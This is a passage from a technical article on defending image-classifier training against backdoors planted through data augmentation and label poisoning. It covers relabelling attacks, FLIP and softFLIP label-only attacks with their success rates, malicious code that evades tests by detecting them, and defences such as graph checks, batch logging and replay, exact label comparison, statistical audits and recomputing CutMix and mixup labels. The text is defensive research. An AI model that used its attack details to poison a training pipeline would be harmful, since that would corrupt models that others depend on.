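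The proposed defence uses the computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the model's input to the loss. PyTorch builds this record to calculate gradients. Normal training has one path through the model, but the attack adds another for the triggered copies. An expert examines the graph of an honest training step and signs it, and the program checks that every later step has exactly the same graph. The check has to run at every step because the attack can work even if it affects only some of them.

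The defence assumes the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot tamper with the signed graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that compares graphs, and knew of no efficient way to evade the check under those assumptions.

Checking the signed graph does not detect poison added during augmentation, because the graph records the operations but not the pixels and labels that pass through them. In the worked example with ten images, the batch reaches the model with a rotated ship labelled 0. The model applies the same convolutions as it would to an upright ship labelled 8, and the loss function performs the same calculation. The graph therefore matches the signed one, and the model learns the backdoor.

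The version of Flareon that learns its warps may be an exception, because gradients must flow back from the loss to the warps, which would extend the graph to include the warping step. The malicious AugMix could leave a similar trace if it returned its images with their calculation history attached, but one extra command would remove it. Both points are inferences from the published code, and neither trace would help detect fixed warps or false labels.

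### Why spot checks miss short attacks

Inspecting a few captured batches works well against an attack that runs constantly. If the relabelling attack poisons 20% of images, a batch of 128 will almost certainly contain several poisoned images. If an attack affects only 10% of batches, a random sample of 30 batches has about a 4% chance of missing it.

The malicious AugMix affected far fewer, only ten of the 3,920 batches in a run with batches of 128.

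| Batches captured at random | Chance of including a manipulated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a tester could capture a manipulated batch without recognising it. Checking the end of the run, where the experiment put its ten batches, would stop helping if an attacker chose another time.

### Logging every batch for later replay

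A log of the whole run lets a team check any batch afterwards. For each image, it should contain the position in the dataset, the pass number, the random seed, the settings applied and a hash of the final image and label. The log should also include hashes of the code and weight files. The hash of the final image and label is best calculated immediately before the batch enters the model, in code that the augmentation library does not control.

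Hashes make such a log practical. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ImageNet experiment made 90 passes through 1,281,167 images. Storing every augmented image at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 17 TB uncompressed, compared with 3.7 GB for a 32-byte hash of each. With small images like CIFAR-10's, a team could save the augmented images themselves.

To replay a batch, the team loads the same stored images, applies the logged settings and compares the new hashes with the old ones. The team should use the reference implementation, because the suspect code would reproduce the poison and the hashes would match.

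A hash changes completely if a single pixel differs in its last digit, so the reference has to reproduce the output exactly. That may require the same processor type and library versions. If an exact match is impossible, the team can save the images from a random selection of batches and compare them within a tolerance, but this has the same limits as a spot check.

Malicious code could also try many seeds and keep whichever made the honest augmentation produce the image most useful to the attacker. The reference would then reproduce that image exactly from the logged seed. Random search was too weak for the AugMix attack, but it was enough for the earlier batch-ordering attack. A team can prevent this selection by calculating each seed from the pass number, the image's position and a secret value for the run. During replay, the team recalculates the seeds and compares them with the logged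 ones to find any that the code replaced.

### Code that detects a test

Malicious code can behave normally whenever it appears to be under test. A batch of one image, a short run, an active profiler or a thousand copies of the same label could each reveal the test. The label-swap test is especially easy to recognise, because code with a small classifier could detect that every label is wrong. The loss-code attack already includes a delay that could evade a short test. In the ImageNet run from scratch, it waited until the loss fell below 2, and another version used the last 100 loss values to estimate when training was nearly finished. Augmentation code does not normally have access to the loss, but it could use a step counter instead.

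Testing during real training is therefore safer. The program can send each batch to the suspect code as usual, and send copies with swapped labels to a second process that starts from the same state. Random swaps that leave most labels correct are harder for the code to recognise than a batch with identical labels.

Replaying a complete log goes further, because it checks the batches that the model actually trained on. If the code passed every test but tampered with those batches, the reference could not reproduce the logged hashes. This check fails for a poisoned generator because there is no separate reference. The only way to reproduce its images is to run the same weights again, so the hashes will match despite the poisoning.

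## Checking labels that augmentation should leave unchanged

Rotation, blur and other label-preserving augmentations should return every label unchanged. A team that has the original labels can therefore compare them with the returned ones automatically, without judging whether each label fits its image. Rance and colleagues proposed a manual version of this check. The automatic version below is an inference from how their relabelling attack works, and there appears to be no published trial of it.

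### Comparing every label with the stored one

The pipeline carries each example's index, its position in the stored dataset, along with the image and label. The program compares this label with the one stored at that index just before it computes the loss.

```
reference = labels read from the original files
for each training batch:
    images, labels, indices = the batch as it reaches the loss
    for each position j in the batch:
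        if labels[j] differs from reference[indices[j]]:
            report indices[j], labels[j] and the pass number
```

Suppose the ship in the worked example is number 31,402 in the dataset. Its stored label is 8, but it reaches the loss function with label 0, so the program reports it. At *p* = 0.2, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images should produce about 9,000 reports. The code also rotates about 1,000 airplanes, which cause no mismatch because their label was already 0. Rotation code without a backdoor produces no reports, so even one report needs an explanation.

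Checking every label on every pass is better than inspecting samples, which could miss an attack that runs in only ten batches. The check also runs during real training, after the augmentation has finished with the batch, so malicious code has little chance to detect it and suspend the attack. Over 300 passes through CIFAR-10, the check makes 15 million integer comparisons, which take negligible computation compared with the training itself.

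Some legitimate steps change labels, such as renumbering the classes or label smoothing, which moves a little weight from the correct class to the others. The team should apply the same reviewed steps to the stored labels before comparing them with the pipeline's output.

### How shuffling, caching and wrappers can defeat the check

Training code normally shuffles the dataset on every pass, so the third image in a batch is usually not the third in the file. With ten equally common classes, a program that compared labels by position would report about 90% of them as changed, even if none had been. In PyTorch, the team can generate the shuffled order itself and give it to the DataLoader, which by default returns examples in that order. The team can then match each label to its original without passing the order through the augmentation code.

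Malicious code can also shuffle the images within a batch and leave the labels where they are. In the worked example, it could put the rotated ship in position 5, where the stored image is an airplane. The label there still matches the stored label, 0, so the check passes, but the model trains on a rotated ship labelled "airplane". To detect this, the team has to confirm that each image comes from the stored image with the same index, for example by replaying the batch with a reference implementation.

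Many dataset objects keep their labels in an in-memory array, which a Python function can overwrite. If the augmentation code changes a label there and the check then reads its reference label from the same array, the two labels will match and the check will miss the change. A separate process should load the reference labels from the original files, whose hash the team has verified.

A wrapper around the dataset can renumber the examples. A harmless wrapper might repeat images from rare classes, making example 50,003 a second copy of example 17. The check then needs the original index. A malicious wrapper that supplies the indices could return the rotated ship with an airplane's index and label. Counting how often each index appears would help detect this, because each should appear exactly once in an ordinary pass.

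### How many labels to sample

Sometimes a team can only inspect samples, for instance because a supplier delivers augmented batches without indices. The calculation starts in the same way as for a generator's malicious images: if a share *q* of the labels is wrong, *n* random labels are all right with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, this probability has to be 0.05:

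(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05)

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

The result has to be rounded up. For small values of *q*, it is close to 3/*q*.

| Share of wrong labels | Example | Labels to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Relabelling attack with *p* = 0.2 and ten equal classes | 16 |
| 9% | The same attack with *p* = 0.1 | 32 |
| 3% | 1,500 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | 99 |
| 1% | 500 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | 299 |
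| 0.1% | 50 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | 2,995 |

If all 299 labels in a sample are right, a share of 1% or more is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

The formula assumes that the sample comes from the whole run. If the relabelling code ran in only ten of 3,920 batches, about 0.046% of all labels would be wrong, and the team would need to check about 6,500 labels. Taking them from a few complete batches would be much less effective than spreading them over the run, because most batches would contain no wrong labels.

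### Reviewer error and innocent oddities

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a wrong label. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes this as trivial for many ordinary backdoor attacks, such as one that labels a truck "deer". It is harder when the true class and the labelled class look alike.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often people disagree with CIFAR-10's official labels. Three paid workers independently labelled each training image. About 18% of individual labels differed from the official ones, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. For 40.21% of the images, at least one worker disagreed with the official label. Workers most often confused trucks and automobiles, about 25–30% of the time.

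Reviewer errors at that rate would hide a small attack. A random sample of 299 labels with 1% wrong contains about three planted errors. A reviewer who disagreed with 18% of the correct labels would flag about 53 more, and a majority vote of three reviewers would still flag about 27. Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognised only 82% of wrong labels, the share they could detect would fall from 1% to 0.82%, and the sample would have to grow from 299 to 364 to keep the same chance of finding at least one.

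These figures are only a rough guide. The workers chose labels from scratch for images 32 pixels across, for a base pay of three cents per ten images. Someone who checks a proposed label on a large photograph should do better.

Augmentation code without a backdoor can also make a correct label look wrong. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, but its label is still 6. A random crop may cut out the dog and leave a patch of grass labelled "dog". The exact check would flag neither image, because neither label has changed. The upside-down 6 is still bad for training, so the team should restrict the rotation.

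Other label errors were in the dataset from the start. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) reports several in MNIST, which had been presumed error-free, and estimates that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet had the broader label "projectile". When a label looks wrong, the reviewer should therefore first compare it with the stored label, if there is one. If they differ, the pipeline changed the label. If they match, the reviewer should check the stored image to see whether the label was already wrong.

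### Auditing labels without a trusted original

If a team has no original labels it can trust, for example because one supplier provides both the dataset and the augmentation, it can still compare the labels an image receives on different passes. These should always agree. The relabelling attack draws new random numbers on each pass, so at *p* = 0.2 a ship would keep label 8 through ten passes only about 11% of the time. This test is also an inference. It would miss code that gives an image the same wrong label on every pass.

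Statistical audits look for labels that don't fit their images. Most use features, the list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image. Similar images should have similar features.

Nearest-neighbour disagreement is the simplest of these audits. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, define it as the share of an image's *k* nearest neighbours that have a different label. If a photo of a dog is labelled "airplane" and 19 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "dog", its score is at least 0.95. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) used the same idea to identify nearly all the poisoned images from two attacks, while removing few clean ones.

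A class prototype is the average of the features of all images with the same label. The audit scores an image by taking its highest similarity to any prototype and subtracting its similarity to the prototype for its own label. Suppose an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the dog prototype, 0.3 to the airplane prototype, and less to the rest. Its score is 0 if it is labelled "dog" and 0.5 if it is labelled "airplane". The averages also include mislabelled images, which can shift a prototype towards their features.

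Confident Learning uses a model's predicted probabilities to find mislabelled images. The team divides the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so that the model cannot simply have memorized them. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives that class on images with that label. If the threshold for dogs is 0.8 and the model gives an image labelled "airplane" a probability of 0.85 for dog, the method counts the image as a mislabelled dog. If several classes pass their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of them.

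Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labelling error depends on the true class and not on the particular image. This is reasonable for many honest mistakes, since a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but it fails if an attacker relabels only rotated images. Even without an attacker, the method can differ from human judgement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

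All of these audits can miss false labels if the team trains the model on the suspect labels. In the worked example, such a model learns that rotated images are airplanes, so it would predict "airplane" for a rotated ship and the false label would look correct. Dividing the data into parts would not help, because every part contains rotated images with label 0.

SPECTRE tries to use this weakness as evidence. It builds on *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which observed that a poisoned class contains a large clean group and a small corrupted one. If the groups' average features are far enough apart, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, can separate them. The calculation finds the direction in which the features vary most, but the groups may differ in another direction.

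An invented example shows how SPECTRE avoids this problem. Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the poisoned images are shifted by 3 in the second direction. The older method checks the first direction and misses them. SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean data with a method that a few poisoned examples cannot distort much, then rescales the features so that the clean data has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The poisoned images are now six standard deviations from the clean average.

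SPECTRE then gives each image an outlier score, removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest. Hayase and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had poisoned. With 250 poisoned images, this means removing 375, at least 125 of them clean. A real defender has to guess how many images are poisoned. The defender also does not know which class the attacker chose, so SPECTRE examines each class and picks the one with the highest average score. It picked the right class in every tested attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

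### How FLIP plants a backdoor with labels alone

In the relabelling attack, the model trains on images that contain the trigger. FLIP, the attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changes only labels, so the trigger never appears in the victim's training images.

1. The attacker trains an "expert" model on an openly poisoned copy of the dataset, with triggers and false labels, and saves its weights at intervals.
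2. The attacker searches for soft labels that make clean images move a model's weights in the same way as the poisoned ones moved the expert's.
3. The attacker turns the soft labels into hard ones, and changes only those where the search most strongly preferred a wrong class.

The second step resembles the malicious AugMix, but the search adjusts labels instead of mixing proportions. Starting from the same saved weights, it takes one training step with the poisoned batch and another with the clean images and adjusted labels. It then divides the squared distance between the two results by the squared length of the poisoned batch's step. Suppose a single weight starts at 1.0, the poisoned batch moves it to 1.4, and the adjusted labels move it to 1.3. The measure is then 0.1² / 0.4², or about 0.06, and a perfect imitation would give 0.

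The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Attack success is the share of truck images with the trigger that the model classified as deer.

| Labels changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% |

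The attack's success depends heavily on which images are relabelled. Relabelling 1,500 random images from the source class gave a success rate of only 23.0%. FLIP was also much weaker when the trigger was three altered pixels, with a success rate of 29.9% after 1,500 labels were changed.

Augmentation code could carry a list of FLIP's label changes for a well-known public dataset, although nobody appears to have tried this. The code would need to recognise particular images, so a `target_transform` that receives only a label would not be enough. The attacker would also have to know the dataset in advance. With 1,500 label changes, the success rate was 21.8% when the attacker had 20% of the victim's images and 74.1% when the attacker had 40%.

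The exact check would report all 1,500 changes on the first pass if the augmentation code made them. But if a dishonest annotator changed the labels before the team stored the dataset, the stored labels would be wrong too, so the comparison would find nothing and the team would need a statistical audit. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested three such audits on the strongest version of the attack in the table. Two left attack success at 79.4% and 86.3%, while SPECTRE reduced it to 1.7%.

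### Dey and Islam's tests of label audits

Dey and Islam asked whether such audits perform poorly because of the statistic they calculate or the features they use. They used FLIP to change 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3% of the training set, with the same wave-pattern trigger. They then ran the same audits on these labels with features from different networks. One was DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, which they did not train further.

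The table shows how well nearest-neighbour disagreement found the changed labels when the attack made the model classify dogs with the trigger as cats. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Network that supplied the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
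| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 |
| The same classifier design trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The last network was meant to explain the first result. A classifier's features work very well for this task unless the classifier has learned from the suspect labels. A defender could not use this network, because anyone with clean labels does not need an audit.

This does not apply to audits that ignore labels and look for unusual images within a class. One such audit, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups. Its AUROC on the dog-to-cat attack fell from 0.903 to 0.122 when Dey and Islam switched it to DINOv2's features, because it relies on the poisoned classifier's learned response to the trigger, which DINOv2 lacks.

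#### What the audits delete

An audit also removes some images with correct labels. The next table shows how many of these each method deleted to catch 90% of the changed labels. "Trimmed prototypes" is the prototype audit, but it recalculates each class average after leaving out the 20% of images furthest from that average. This method used DINOv2's features, and the others used the poisoned classifier.

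| Audit | Truck-to-deer attack | Dog-to-cat attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototypes | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| Highest training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The comparison puts SPECTRE at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was not given the target class and so had to delete the same share of every class. When Dey and Islam supplied the target class, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the changed labels in the dog-to-cat attack and deleted only 1,739 clean images. A real defender would not know the target class, and also could not stop at exactly 90%, since that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

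#### What happened after retraining

To measure protection directly, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and trained new classifiers. For the prototype audit, they set the number of deletions to the number of images whose label differed from those of more than half of their 20 nearest neighbours, which a defender could calculate. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
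|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

Even a perfect audit would not bring the dog-to-cat figures to zero, because a classifier trained on clean labels mistook 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. But the prototype audit still left a substantial backdoor. After that audit, the car-to-truck and cat-to-dog attacks also still succeeded about 24% of the time.

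Dey and Islam linked this to how many images an attacker could relabel without making them stand out from their neighbours. An attacker could relabel 265 dog images as "cat" this way, but no truck images as "deer". The count does not predict how much of an attack will survive, since counts of 72, 82 and 265 all led to about 24%. Only the truck-to-deer attack supports the link between a count of zero and complete removal.

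A better detection score did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, each audit below used DINOv2's features and deleted 2,728 images.

| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC gave the most protection. AUROC measures how well an audit ranks all 50,000 images, but only the 2,728 most suspicious are deleted. A team can therefore compare audits better by planting a known backdoor in a copy of its data, retraining after each audit and measuring the attack success rate.

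#### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows which audit the defender uses and has its code. This attacker changes only labels whose scores stay below a chosen limit. When the attacker tried to evade the prototype audit in the dog-to-cat attack, that audit caught 1.4% of the changed labels, while nearest-neighbour disagreement caught 58.5% of them. The neighbour audit was also much harder to evade, as the attacker could change only five labels at the same limit, compared with 579 for the prototype audit.

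However, using the audit that the attacker had not prepared for gave no clear benefit after retraining. When the attacker evaded the prototype audit, attack success was 24.17% with the prototype audit and 22.20% with the neighbour audit, a difference too small to establish with three runs. When the attacker evaded the neighbour audit, attack success was slightly higher with the prototype audit, at 15.77%, than with the neighbour audit, at 13.77%. Either way, deletion lowered attack success by only four or five points.

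Most of the fall from 94.67% happened because the attacker had to avoid suspicious labels. An audit can therefore weaken an attack even when it catches few of the changes. But a more capable attacker could do better, because this one chose which labels to change but did not search again for the best replacements.

#### Applying the results to augmentation

Dey and Islam audited stored labels, not the output of an augmentation pipeline, and they ran DINOv2 on unaugmented images. All their experiments used CIFAR-10 and one type of classifier. DINOv2 represents such images well but might be much less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures.

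Their method is probably safest on augmented data if it takes the features from the stored image and the label from the batch. The rotated ship would then be judged as an upright ship, and its neighbours would be other ships. If DINOv2 processed the augmented version, the nearest neighbours might be other rotated images, which the attack has also labelled "airplane". This approach is an inference, and it requires a reliable index to match each label with its stored image.

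The audit is quick enough to try. Processing CIFAR-10's training images with DINOv2 took about 8% as long as training the classifier once, and the team can reuse the features for every later pass. SPECTRE first needs a classifier trained on the suspect data, so the complete procedure takes about two training runs.

### Why clean-label attacks pass every label comparison

A label comparison can only detect changed labels. The backdoored DAGAN, the malicious AugMix and Flareon all return the label they received, so neither the exact check nor a comparison of labels between passes would find a mismatch at any point in the run, just as with clean code.

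Checks that also consider the image are more likely to catch the DAGAN attack. For example, nearest-neighbour disagreement would probably flag the attack's images of zeros labelled 1 if the features came from the generated images. It would not help with Flareon or AugMix, because their images still match their labels.

SPECTRE looks for unusual features instead of wrong labels, so it can detect some clean-label attacks. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, it removed every poisoned image from attacks that used 62, 125 or 250 correctly labelled images in one class. But it relies on poisoned images being a small minority. Flareon warps 80% of the images in each batch, across every class, so SPECTRE would be more likely to flag the unwarped images as outliers.

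## Checking labels after CutMix and mixup

CutMix and mixup change almost every label by design, so the exact check does not work for them and a team has to recalculate each label. The checks below are inferences from how the two methods work, and nobody appears to have published a trial of them on malicious code.

### How the two methods combine labels

In *mixup* (2017), Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced mixup, which blends two whole images. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the images, *y*₁ and *y*₂ their labels, and λ a number between 0 and 1. Each label is a list with a 1 for the image's class and a 0 for every other class.

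new image = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂

new label = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in a photo of a dog and 100 in a photo of a ship. With λ = 0.7, the pixel becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 ship.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, use the same formula for the label but a different one for the image:

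new image = *M* · *x*₁ + (1 − *M*) · *x*₂

*M* is a mask that is 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The label weights should match the areas, so λ is the share of the picture that still comes from the first image.

The code draws λ at random, then makes the patch √(1 − λ) times as wide and as high as the image, so it covers 1 − λ of the image. With λ = 0.75 and an image of 32 × 32 pixels, the patch measures 16 × 16. The code places the patch's centre at random, so part of the patch can fall outside the image. If the centre is four pixels below the top edge, the patch loses its top four rows, measures 16 × 12 and covers 192 of the 1,024 pixels, or 0.1875 of the image. The correct label is then 0.8125 dog and 0.1875 ship, rather than the 0.75 and 0.25 given by the original λ. Yun and colleagues' algorithm therefore recalculates λ from the actual patch.

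A reference implementation should follow the equations in the CutMix paper, not the pseudocode in its appendix. The pseudocode leaves the image's width and height out of the patch size, so it would paste patches only about one pixel across.

### Why stored labels and human judgement are not enough

The stored label of the dog photo is 5, and the correct label after CutMix is 0.8125 dog and 0.1875 ship. Checking whether the two match would flag this image and nearly every other mixed image in the run. A looser rule, such as requiring the stored class to keep the largest weight, would also fail. If λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, mixup gives the second image the larger weight half the time.

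A person would also find many correct labels odd. The patch might contain only sky from the ship photo, but the label still gives "ship" a weight of 0.1875. Or the patch might cover the whole dog, leaving a picture of grass labelled mostly "dog". In a mixup image with λ = 0.95, the second photo is barely visible. Few people could tell by eye whether a patch covers 19% or 25% of an image.

A team could avoid the problem by turning off CutMix and mixup, but its model would lose some accuracy. In tests by Yun and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified 23.68% of images without either method, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix.

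### The attack that uses CutMix as its trigger

Rance and colleagues exploited this difficulty with a version of their relabelling attack that uses a pasted patch as the trigger. They trained one set of models with patches from images of class 0, the attacker's chosen class, and another with patches from other classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Source of the patch | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
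|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 / 9.84 | 94.43 / 10.08 | 78.13 / 2.33 |
| Image of class 0 | 98.83 / 80.78 | 94.43 / 99.34 | 77.44 / 99.33 |
| Image of another class | 98.69 / 84.16 | 94.56 / 99.48 | 77.49 / 99.23 |

On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with no loss of clean accuracy. Patches from other classes worked just as well as patches from class 0 (airplanes), so the model must have learned to respond to the presence of a pasted patch rather than to airplanes in it. An attacker could activate the backdoor by pasting in a rectangle from almost any photo.

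The attack was weaker on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits have large black backgrounds. A patch of black pixels pasted onto a black background changes nothing, so the image contains no trigger.

The general algorithm for the relabelling attack sets the label to 0 outright. For the CutMix version, Rance and colleagues say only that they trained the models to "map triggered images to class 0". They don't state whether class 0 received all or only part of the label's weight, so an audit should cover both possibilities. In the workshop version, they say that users would be unlikely to detect this backdoor without checking for it explicitly.

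### Recomputing every mixed label

In the explicit check, the pipeline saves a copy of the batch just before the mixing step, with each image's index in the dataset. Just after the step, it saves the result, along with the index of each image's partner and the position of the patch. The program then recalculates each label from the stored labels.

```
for each mixed image:
    a, b = stored labels of the two source images
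    confirm that the pixels match the logged sources and patch
    if any class other than a and b has weight: report
    kept = 1 - patch area / image area
    expected = kept on class a, plus (1 - kept) on class b
    if largest difference(label, expected) > tolerance: report
```

If both sources are dogs, the two weights add up to 1.0 for "dog".

The program should again read *a* and *b* from the original files. Otherwise, malicious code could change the labels before the mixing step, and CutMix would combine the false labels in the right proportions.

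The pixels need checking because the log may come from the code under suspicion. Malicious code could make a weight of 0.8 for "airplane" look correct by logging a larger patch than it pasted. In a correctly implemented CutMix, every pixel inside the logged patch matches the second image at the same position, and every pixel outside it matches the first. This comparison is less reliable for images like MNIST digits, where large areas are identical in both sources.

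For mixup, the program can calculate λ from the pixels. In the earlier example, values of 200, 100 and 170 give λ = (170 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.7. Apart from rounding, every pixel that differs between the two sources should give the same λ.

The next table shows the two label checks for a dog photo with a 16 × 12 patch from a photo of a ship or an airplane. The attacker wants the model to predict "airplane".

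| What the code does | Label returned | Weight outside the two source classes? | Recomputed weights differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes a ship, sets the label to airplane | 1.0 airplane | Yes | Yes |
| Pastes a ship, moves a tenth of the weight to airplane | 0.73125 dog, 0.16875 ship, 0.1 airplane | Yes | Yes |
| Pastes an airplane, sets the label to airplane | 1.0 airplane | No | Yes |
| Pastes an airplane, exchanges the two weights | 0.1875 dog, 0.8125 airplane | No | Yes |
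| Pastes an airplane on purpose, labels it correctly | 0.8125 dog, 0.1875 airplane | No | No |

Recomputing the weights catches every false label in the table. The simpler check for weight on other classes is still useful because it needs only the two source indices, not a log of the patch. But it would miss the version of the attack that uses patches from class 0, because "airplane" is then one of the two permitted classes.

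### How small a discrepancy can matter

The check needs some tolerance for rounding. If the pipeline stores labels as 16-bit decimals, a correct weight can be off by about 0.0002, so a tolerance of 0.001 is ample. A much larger tolerance may be unsafe, because an attack called softFLIP suggests that labels that are 80% right can still be effective poison.

softFLIP comes from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* and uses the same search for soft labels as FLIP. Instead of rounding the results to hard labels, it blends each one with the image's true label:

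new label = α × true label + (1 − α) × label from the search

At α = 0.8, the true class keeps at least 80% of the weight on every image. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of classifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent.

| α | Faint waves, ResNet-32 | Faint waves, ResNet-18 | Small patch in each corner, ResNet-32 | Three altered pixels, ResNet-32 |
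|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.04 / 100 | 92.97 / 98.7 | 88.05 / 100 | 88.02 / 44.5 |
| 0.6 | 90.45 / 99.9 | 93.25 / 95.6 | 88.99 / 100 | 89.10 / 31.1 |
| 0.8 | 91.02 / 99.0 | 93.67 / 86.1 | 89.86 / 100 | 91.64 / 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 91.95 / 25.3 | 93.91 / 33.6 | 90.85 / 100 | 92.04 / 0.1 |

The attack succeeded every time with the corner patches, even though each label gave at least 90% of its weight to the right class. The three-pixel trigger, also FLIP's weakest, almost completely stopped working as α rose.

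The extra detail in a soft label helps the attacker. With faint waves as the trigger, ResNet-18 and α = 0.8, softFLIP succeeded 86.1% of the time, while a comparison attack that used rounded versions of the corrupted labels succeeded 57.3% of the time.

A check of only the highest-weighted class would pass every label at α = 0.8 or 0.9. The labels could also look like ordinary label smoothing at a glance, but smoothing gives every wrong class the same small weight, whereas softFLIP's weights differ from image to image. A reviewer would have even less reason to question the labels in a pipeline that uses CutMix, where soft labels are normal. Recomputing the labels would expose the changes if the tolerance is well below 0.1.

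The softFLIP experiments did not use CutMix or mixup, so they don't show how much of the backdoor would survive mixing. Like FLIP, softFLIP requires advance knowledge of the dataset.

Some soft labels come from a model's predictions instead of a formula. The researchers designed softFLIP for knowledge distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's predictions. An ordinary backdoored teacher did not pass its backdoor to the student, which assigned only 0.2% of triggered images to the attacker's class, but softFLIP's labels did create a backdoor. A team that combines CutMix with a teacher's predictions cannot recompute the labels from the patch area. It would have to run a teacher it trusts on the same images or fall back on a statistical audit such as SPECTRE, which the researchers recommend.

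### Comparing class totals before and after mixing

A team that can see the labels entering and leaving the mixing step, but not which images the code paired, can still add up each class's weight across the batch before and after mixing. Untampered code leaves these totals unchanged if all images share the same λ and each image serves as a partner exactly once, so that the partners are a permutation (a reordering) of the batch.

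The proof is short. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the labels before mixing, *S* their sum, and π(*i*) the partner of image *i*. The sum after mixing is

Σ [λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*_π(*i*)] = λ Σ *y*ᵢ + (1 − λ) Σ *y*_π(*i*) = λ*S* + (1 − λ)*S* = *S*

The second sum equals *S* because it contains the same labels in a different order. For example, in a batch of four images, each image could receive a patch from the one before it, with the first receiving one from the last.

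| Image | Partner | Dog | Ship | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Airplane | 0.8125 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Dog | Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | Dog | 0.1875 | 0.8125 | 0 |
| Airplane | Ship | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The batch had two dogs, a ship and an airplane before mixing, and the totals are still 2, 1 and 1.

With ten equally common classes, each class has an average total label weight of 12.8 in a batch of 128. If malicious code sets 10% of the batch's labels to class 0, that class keeps 90% of its own weight, or 11.52, and gains 12.8 from the relabelled images, so its total rises to about 24.3. Legitimate mixing does not change the total, so even one relabelled image would normally be visible.

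If λ differs between images, the totals vary slightly by chance. With mixup and uniformly random weights, the total for class 0 in such a batch would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. An increase of 11.5 would still be obvious, but relabelling 1% of the images would add only about 1.2, too little to detect reliably in one batch. Adding up the totals over one pass through CIFAR-10 makes this smaller change detectable, because the 390 full batches would give class 0 an excess of about 450, compared with a standard deviation of about 27.

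Checking the totals cannot catch every false label. The proof holds for any λ, so code that swapped the two weights on every image in a batch would pass. So would code that swapped the labels of a dog image and a ship image. Recomputing each label would catch both errors.

### Harmless differences between libraries

Legitimate implementations differ in ways that can make clean code fail an audit. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._augment* pairs each image with the previous one in the batch and uses one λ for the whole batch, so the class totals should match exactly. Kornia, as documented in *2D mix transforms*, picks partners at random and normally draws a new λ and patch for each image.

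| Implementation | Partner | Weight | What the code returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Previous image in the batch | One per batch | Mixed label |
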